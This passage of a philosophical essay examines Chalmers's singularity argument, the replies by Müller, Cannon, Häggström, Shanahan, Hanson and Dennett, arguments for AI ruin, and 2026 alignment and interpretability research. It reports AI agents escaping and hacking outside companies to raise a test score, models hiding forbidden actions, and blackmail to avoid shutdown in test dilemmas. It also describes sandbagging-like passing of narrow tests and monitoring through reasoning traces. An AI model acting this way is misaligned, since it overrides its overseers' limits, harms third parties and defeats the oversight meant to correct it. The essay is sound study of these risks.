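Müller and Cannon have a more radical objection. They reduce the usual argument for existential risk, here meaning the risk of human extinction, to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but they think the first concerns general intelligence, the broad human kind, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

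Müller and Cannon argue that neither meaning of "intelligence" works for both premises. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans do. A purely instrumental one is like a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, whereas a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. A Go program that knows nothing beyond the board is harmless. But if it can work out that it might win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off, Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

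Häggström answers that the program could consider that thought and still not accept it, because it can judge whether another goal would be better only by its present goal. A system whose goal is to maximise paperclips would compare that goal with caring about ecosystems by which leads to more paperclips. It will nearly always keep its present goal. The exceptions are strategic, for instance if a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the system changes its goal.

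Häggström argues that moral reflection would save humanity only if three disputed claims all hold: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. He is sceptical but doesn't rule this out. He also concedes that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is partly what is in dispute.

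Häggström's argument is stronger. Müller and Cannon show that a superintelligent system would be able to reflect on its goals, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. They would need to show that reflection reliably leads to goals under which humans survive, but they say that some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome. Chalmers's argument is also less vulnerable to their objection than the one they criticize, because one version of his argument doesn't rely on the notion of intelligence.

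The OpenAI agents that hacked outside companies to raise a test score are a small real example of the behaviour that Müller and Cannon found hard to make sense of. They took a very wide view of the means they could use but kept their narrow goal.

### Outgrowing ordinary motives

In *Satori Before Singularity*, written for the symposium on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) suggests that an AI without a biological heritage might escape what he sees as a limit of the human mind. Shanahan thinks people can't help seeing themselves as subjects cut off from the world. In his view, this habit causes both the fear of death and philosophical puzzles such as how the mind relates to the body. He imagines a society of AIs that regularly split into copies and merge again. Each individual would exist so briefly that the idea of a lasting self would have little use.

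Shanahan calls such beings "post-reflective" and compares their condition to enlightenment in Zen Buddhism. He expects their motives to fit neither the benevolent nor the psychopathic stereotype of AI. He sees no reason they would want to produce successors. If they were the only possible kind of AI+, their lack of interest would be a motivational defeater, and the intelligence explosion would stop there.

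Chalmers replied mostly with a joke. He found it striking that superintelligent beings would hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan liked best, and suggested that by the same reasoning AI++ systems would "certainly be dualists". More seriously, he expected them to have philosophical insights that nobody has anticipated. This answers Shanahan's philosophical predictions well, but it doesn't address the point about motives.

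Shanahan's idea about motives resembles Kant's, since in both cases enough insight changes what a mind wants. It is less reassuring, though, because a being that stops caring about itself does not necessarily start caring about humans. Instrumental convergence also does not depend on attachment to a self. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that an AI "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", which is equally true of a selfless AI that still has a goal. Shanahan allows that AI++ might arrive before any such change, and that powerful and destructive AIs could remain at an earlier stage forever.

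### Designing for good values

If intelligence doesn't lead to good values on its own, designers have to build them in. Chalmers would prefer to begin with human-based AI, meaning emulated or enhanced human brains, because these systems would start with roughly human values, whose faults are at least familiar. Those values could still drift. Emulations that care about self-preservation might come to value emulations above biological humans, and designers might be tempted to adjust the systems. Chalmers doubted that anyone could hold back other kinds of AI research until human-based AI succeeded, and the machine learning systems of 2026 confirm his doubt.

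For AI that does not start from a human brain, Chalmers suggests values such as human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, peace, justice and scientific progress. If a system is designed to value the fulfilment of human values, whatever they are, it might find it easiest to change what humans value. If it is instead designed to value the same things as humans directly, it might end up competing with them for those things.

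How designers instil values in a system depends on how they make it. If they program it directly to follow decision theory, it will have a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. Whoever writes that function controls the system's values. With learning or artificial evolution, designers control only the starting state, the algorithm and the process. They can reward or select certain actions, but they can't directly specify the values that result. Evolution worries Chalmers most, because systems that have survived by reproducing successfully are not especially likely to defer to another species.

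Good values in the first AI+ would also have to last through many generations of successors. Chalmers said they could be lost if a system in an emergency built a powerful successor without time to get its values right, or if a redesign had unforeseen effects. Even if each of the 49 generations in the earlier example had only an independent 1% chance of corrupting the values it passed on, the chance of at least one failure would be about 39%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wanted designers to prove mathematically that a system and all its successors would stay benign. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to come about this way, but still considered it something to aim for.

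His other proposal is to slow the intelligence explosion down. Designers would give the first AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, as a deliberate motivational defeater. People would study these systems before deciding whether to build the next generation, which would have the same aversion. Chalmers calls the plan far from foolproof. It requires designers to instil at least one value reliably, and he recognised that competition works against it. Developers in 2026 do nearly the opposite by using each generation of models to speed up work on the next.

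Chalmers thinks that confining AI systems may be useful early on but cannot replace giving them good values. The same is true of Goertzel's AI Nanny, which he expected more advanced systems to overtake. A system powerful enough to stop every other AI project would itself be dangerous if its values were wrong.

### Law instead of values

Hanson thinks the focus on values is misplaced. In a 2009 article he argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. People already live peacefully among strangers who want very different things, because law and trade give them reasons to. In the symposium, according to Chalmers, Hanson compared the conflict between humans and machines to the conflict between old and young. The old lose power to each new generation and protect themselves by ordinary means, such as contracts that pay the young to remain loyal.

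Chalmers answers that the gap in power undermines the comparison. Humans may have too little to offer AI+ systems to give them a reason to be loyal, and the systems may have little incentive to respect human law. He had warned in 2010 that the AI systems' own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. He thinks the history of contact between indigenous and invading societies shows that even a fair degree of similarity may not be enough.

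A defender of Hanson could say that AI systems would need law to deal with one another, and that seizing human property might weaken rules they all rely on. This argument is somewhat persuasive while there are many systems of similar strength and humans own much of what the systems need, but less so once the systems can agree on rules that leave humans out. Chalmers concludes that Hanson's approach also depends on AI systems having values within a suitable range. That seems right for AI++, though law could do much to protect humans from weaker systems.

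### What training has achieved by 2026

In 2010 Chalmers could only speculate that learned values would be harder to control than programmed ones, a problem developers have since had to deal with. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, a model has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

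Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well barely helped, lowering the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. But the developers had mostly taught the model to pass one kind of test, and its success on these dilemmas didn't carry over to separate, broader audits.

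A quite different set of training material, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked better. It matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the broader audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

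These results support Chalmers's remark but also qualify it. Rewarding or demonstrating the right actions, the method he described, gave developers only weak control over models' values. Teaching the reasons for those actions gave them much more control than his account would suggest. This slightly resembles Kant's link between reason and morality, but the resemblance is limited because the models learned ethical reasoning from examples people chose, and training can also push models away from it.

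The experiments also raise a difficulty for Häggström's picture of a system that firmly protects a single final goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Such a system has learned from human writing, some of which describes the behaviour its developers want to avoid, so it is neither human-based nor alien in Chalmers's sense.

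Anthropic's encouraging results may not generalize. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar experiment, in which researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through its development. The effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and the two sets of documents led to about the same scores on realistic tests. The models, documents and tests all differed from Anthropic's, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a method that depends so heavily on the details is an unreliable way to instill values that have to survive an intelligence explosion. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that aligning superintelligent models remains an unsolved problem.

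By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that training meant to shape Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow settings. Claude and other systems had by then attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more of what goes wrong. This is a problem for Chalmers's slow explosion, in which people examine each generation before they allow the next. If more capable systems are harder to examine, each pause will have to be longer than the last, or researchers will need much better interpretability tools.

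## Whether AI will have goals of its own: Dennett's objections and Chalmers's later views

The argument that the values of superintelligent systems could lead to disaster works only if those systems have values. In 2010 Chalmers assumed that they would, and described AI systems much as one describes people. Daniel Dennett, his opponent in a long dispute about consciousness, thought that people would not build machines that fit this description, and should not.

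### Dennett's commentary

Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praised the clarity of Chalmers's paper and compared it to an Agatha Christie plot, in which every word counts towards a solution that comes only at the end. Chalmers took Dennett to mean that the paper was only superficially about the singularity and was really about consciousness.

Dennett spent very little time on the case for an intelligence explosion. His one concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an enormous rise on it would still matter, and that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure. The reply is right but incomplete, because a measure could capture something people care about and still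 be a poor guide to the ability to design AI. The version of the argument with two capacities, G and H, handles this better because the self-amplifying ability can differ from the one people care about.

Dennett also thought that talk of the singularity distracts people from a more serious threat, their dependence on the Internet. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify a hundred or so people thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment. This is a good answer about how to divide attention, but dependence on machines became the centre of Dennett's view of AI.

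Chalmers holds that the physical facts about a brain don't by themselves settle whether it is conscious, and Dennett rejects any such gap. Dennett wondered how Chalmers could also believe that a silicon system organised like a brain would be conscious. Chalmers argues for that belief by imagining neurons being swapped for chips that do the same job. He thinks it would be very strange if experience faded away while behaviour stayed the same. He answered Dennett that this argument only puts brains and chips on a par, so if there is a gap between neurons and consciousness, there is an equally large one between chips and consciousness. That seems correct, and in any case his views on consciousness play only a marginal role in the 2010 paper, where he measures intelligence by behaviour.

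### Clueless machines

Three years later, Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, named Chalmers among the idea's "illustrious converts" and described what he considered a nearer danger. He argued that people are gradually handing control of their affairs to machines that can't think, because each step makes sense at the time. For example, nobody does large sums by hand when a calculator is faster. Once a diagnostic system is provably more reliable than any doctor, using it becomes a moral obligation, and a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

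Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people kept up their own skills and didn't overestimate the machines. He doubted they would do either. People had credited ELIZA, a simple chatbot, with understanding it didn't have, and they would be tempted to ask later systems to do more than they were designed for. He concluded that the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

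Dennett's medical example doesn't fit this conclusion very well. The diagnostic system gains authority because it is better than the doctor at diagnosis, and the trouble starts only when people trust it with something else. The more important part of the essay is its account of how people lose control through a series of sensible decisions, without anyone choosing that result. Chalmers later used much the same mechanism to argue against him.

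### Smart tools or artificial colleagues

When Dennett and Chalmers debated superintelligence in New York in 2019, they agreed that conscious, autonomous AI was possible in principle. Dennett thought it would remain only a possibility, like a bridge across the Atlantic, which people could build but won't because it would be expensive and foolish. He wanted "smart tools" instead of "artificial colleagues". By "colleague" he meant something that can share moral responsibility for a decision, and he thought AI was nowhere near able to do that.

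Dennett also objected to making AI tools seem like colleagues. He criticized the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human, for rewarding deception, and he called the humanlike manner of assistants such as Siri false advertising. He expected the problem to be worst in elder care, because lonely people would want a companion and companies would have an incentive to sell them a fake one.

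Chalmers called the vision of smart tools beautiful but doubted that it was realistic. In his example, Google Maps suggests a route and a person drives it, which is how Dennett wanted AI to work. Tesla's cars also worked that way until the company added a button that let the car follow the route itself, at least on freeways. Chalmers expected the same to happen with weapons. An AI might at first only advise a soldier about targets, but in a serious war, waiting for a slow human to approve each shot would be a disadvantage. He saw similar pressures in finance and science, and concluded that "autonomy is going to be very hard to avoid".

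In 2012 Chalmers had given a related answer to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wanted to keep advanced AI confined permanently, even if it seemed benign. Chalmers thought that someone would probably produce an unconfined AI+ eventually, so it would be better if the first one were benign. Both answers rely on competition, because a careful developer can keep a human in charge of every decision but can't make everyone else do so.

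Dennett never really disputed the incentives. He said if Chalmers was right about them, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". He treated autonomy as a synonym for free will and didn't want machines to have it, partly because people could back them up and restore them after any mishap. That would make them invulnerable in a way humans aren't, which would change how people deal with one another. So Dennett and Chalmers disagreed mostly about what would happen, and much less about whether it would be good.

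### Autonomy without consciousness

Chalmers defined autonomy much more simply, as having a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, so a car that drives itself on freeways has a little. The definition requires neither free will nor consciousness, and Chalmers thought goals and power were enough to make AI dangerous.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell had sent a question asking whether there was a middle ground between tools and conscious beings, occupied by programs that pursue goals very competently without being conscious, as AlphaGo does at Go. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems could lack consciousness in any interesting sense. He held that human consciousness depends on being able to examine one's own internal states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. He thought a system could test hypotheses and reason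 about causes without this ability. Since he accepted that a system could be so capable without being conscious, he had no reason to treat the absence of consciousness as a safeguard.

Chalmers thinks consciousness matters to a different question, what people owe to AI. In his view, a system without consciousness is morally like a car, but if most AI systems turn out to be conscious, people can't simply use them as tools. Dennett's policy of building only tools therefore requires knowing which systems are conscious, and he told a story about how badly people judge this. He once took a teaching assistant to see Cog, a robot at MIT that he was sure wasn't conscious. When she shook its hand, the arm moved so smoothly that she screamed, "It's alive!", although the arm was clamped to a bench, separate from the rest of the robot.

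### Objective functions

Chalmers expected autonomous AI to come from machine learning, so he tied the question of goals to the objective function. This is a measure of success that designers choose, such as the number of images a system classifies correctly or whether it wins at Go. Training changes the system so that it does better on the measure, but the designers have little control over how it comes to do so.

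A badly chosen goal can be dangerous without any malice. If designers want people to be happy but use smiles as the test, a powerful enough system might plaster smiles on everyone's faces. Chalmers found failures like this, along with ordinary incentives to make money and win wars, at least as worrying as a machine that sets out to destroy humanity, and much more likely.

An objective function describes what training rewards, but a trained system may end up pursuing something else that happened to go along with the reward. Chalmers came close to saying so when he remarked that evolution had one ultimate objective, reproduction, but produced humans with many small and messy ones. People use contraception, for example, which would make no sense if their goal were to spread their genes. So choosing the right objective function doesn't guarantee that a system will have the right goals, and someone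 still has to find out which goals it has.

Dennett was gloomier about learning as a route to AI. He thought installing goals from the top down, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would be brittle and harder than people expect. Developers who instead let systems learn and evolve would know from the outset that they were not in control. He wasn't very afraid, because he thought the work had barely begun. He estimated that IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was less than 1% of the way to an intelligent, conscious AI, and that turning it into an autonomous agent would take "many person-centuries of work".

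### The agents of 2026

The OpenAI agents that escaped and hacked outside companies to get a higher score are a fair test of this dispute. They had a goal and enough power to pursue it in ways nobody had approved, and people could see the danger without deciding whether the agents were conscious. The agents fit Chalmers's definition of autonomy reasonably well, though we can't tell from one incident how varied their goals were.

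Dennett could answer that the goal wasn't the agents' own, since people had set the test. That is true of the final goal, but nobody gave the agents the goals of escaping and breaking into other companies. His own philosophy also makes it hard to deny that they had goals. He argued that people can take what he called the intentional stance, crediting a system with beliefs and desires, when this is a good way to predict its behaviour, and "it wants a higher score" explains these agents' behaviour very well.

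Dennett's estimate of the work may have been about right, but he mistakenly assumed that so much work would take a long time. A thousand researchers do ten person-centuries of work in a year, so a large industry could finish a task of that size quickly.

Dennett was also right that people might give AI systems more autonomy than the systems could handle. But "clueless" is the wrong word for systems that can break into companies. They were highly competent but too prone to overstep limits, which is closer to the danger Chalmers described. Dennett's advice to build tools may still be good, but it has failed as a forecast.

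### An argument for ruin, with premises

In the spring of 2023 Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical statement of "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion, like his own argument for an intelligence explosion. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly what he had called AI in 2010, and ruin here means that it kills everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with lists of considerations. He held that the case for ruin doesn't depend on one special path, because all the ordinary paths lead there, and that each person has different objections. Chalmers complained that he saw "no clear central chain of reasoning". JonathanErhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, concluded that the two had partly talked past each other, since Chalmers wanted to know how the considerations fit together. After further discussion,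 Chalmers suggested his own formulation.

Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's research institute, said that people who expect ruin don't get there by a crisp deduction. They weigh many pieces of evidence, and different people give them different weights. Chalmers said he would happily settle for a complicated probabilistic argument, though he worried about how much the weights would vary. Bensinger then wrote out an argument about AI that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people can:

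1. By default, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival as an end.
2. By default, they won't value human survival as an end.
3. By default, developers will soon make them capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If these three claims hold and no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is likely to come first, early systems of this kind will very probably kill everyone.
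5. Such a breakthrough is very unlikely to come first.

The first two premises are about goals. The first relies on instrumental convergence, and so supplies the step from indifference to harm that Chalmers left out in 2010. The second relies on the orthogonality thesis and on the difficulty of giving a system the intended values.

Bensinger's notion of a goal is even less demanding than Chalmers's. Bensinger counts a system as having goals if its outputs competently steer the world towards particular outcomes. The system needn't be conscious, have a model of itself, or have a single or stable goal. It can also rely on people to carry out its plans, even if they don't understand what they are helping to do.

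This is a serious problem for Dennett's smart tools, because keeping a human in charge of the final step protects people only if that human can judge the tool's plan. A driver can look at a suggested route and see that it leads into a lake, but someone following a superintelligent system's plan for winning a war might have no comparable way to check it.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises easily support. Suppose someone gives premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 a probability of 80% each, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 41%, and even at 95% each it is about 81%. A 41% chance of extinction would still be terrible, but it falls short of "very likely". Bensinger anticipated this sort of objection and offered to switch to explicit probabilities.

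JonathanErhardt's version is almost entirely about goals, which he represents as utility functions. He argues that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, because resources are limited and maximising one function takes resources away from the others. He concludes that an unreliable way of picking a utility function will most likely pick a hostile one. Developers will use gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by many small corrections, and Erhardt considers it unreliable. He compares it to natural selection, which gave humans various substitutes for the goal of spreading their genes.

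"Most likely hostile" doesn't follow from "unreliable". If only one in a million possible utility functions is friendly to humans, a random draw would almost certainly produce a hostile one. But a training method that produced a friendly one seven times out of ten would also be unreliable. The argument works only if gradient descent is close to random where human values are concerned, and the analogy with natural selection doesn't show that. Most of what evolution made people want, such as food, sex and children, is closely related to spreading genes. Erhardt warned that not all of his arguments are deductively valid. A weaker version would still justify alarm, since nobody should accept a three in ten chance of a hostile superintelligence.

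### Finding out what an AI wants

All these arguments make claims about the goals of AI systems, which developers can't yet observe directly. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) considers how to find them. Interpretability researchers had made the most progress with concepts, such as a model's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers argues that identifying concepts isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying a whole proposition isn't enough, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as its goal.

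Researchers need to know an AI's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or intending that something be so. Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system would take a full description of an AI's workings and list the AI's attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program would record the goal of winning, then the judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. A useful log would therefore include only the active or most important attitudes. Ideally it would also show the AI's reasons.

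To build such a log, researchers need to know what makes an internal state a goal. On many philosophical theories, this depends on the information the state carries or on how the system uses the state. For example, a state that reliably occurs when cats are present may represent cats. For desires, use matters more. Roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. But the same behaviour often fits several possible goals. A model that behaves well in a safety test may want to be harmless, or it may want its developers to release it and believe that they are watching. Chalmers's project therefore needs evidence from inside the system.

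Chalmers finds that current methods work better for beliefs than for goals. In one experiment, researchers located the part of a language model that mattered most for placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see it. But when a prompt began with Rome and the model had to supply the tower, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit hadn't produced a robust belief. The method also checks only one fact at a time and, as it stands, doesn't apply to goals.

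Another method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a network's internal activity whether some proposition is true. Researchers used probes on a network trained to play the board game Othello and could tell which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the changed board. This is good evidence that the network represented the board. But training a probe requires examples with known answers. Researchers can get these for Othello by looking at the board, but to train a probe for goals they would need systems whose goals they already know.

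Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into separate features, don't need a list of propositions in advance. In a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at any moment. One feature was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this needn't mean the model had the goal of being sycophantic, since people can flatter others without having the concept of flattery.

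The easiest method is to read the reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which is in ordinary sentences and may mention goals outright. But Chalmers notes that this reasoning is often inaccurate about what happens inside the model and probably leaves out important attitudes. He expected his project to take decades, which is too long if forecasts of superhuman AI researchers by 2027 are right.

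He also responds to the objection that AI systems have no minds and therefore no desires. He uses a less demanding notion of goals, as he did with autonomy in 2019. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70 without our having to credit it with a mind. He treats whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires as a separate question, which he thinks interpretability might also help to answer.

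Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a pure language model's attitudes are about words or about the world, because the model acts mainly by producing text and its initial goal is to predict words. He does think such models can represent at least the structure of the world. The question is easier for agents that also operate computers, because their actions are directed at things outside the text.

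If even a thermostat has goals, then having goals doesn't by itself make a system dangerous. The danger depends on which goals the system has, how many ways it can find to pursue them, and how much power it has. Researchers can test the last two by watching what the system does. Thought logging is supposed to reveal which goals it has, but no existing method does so reliably.
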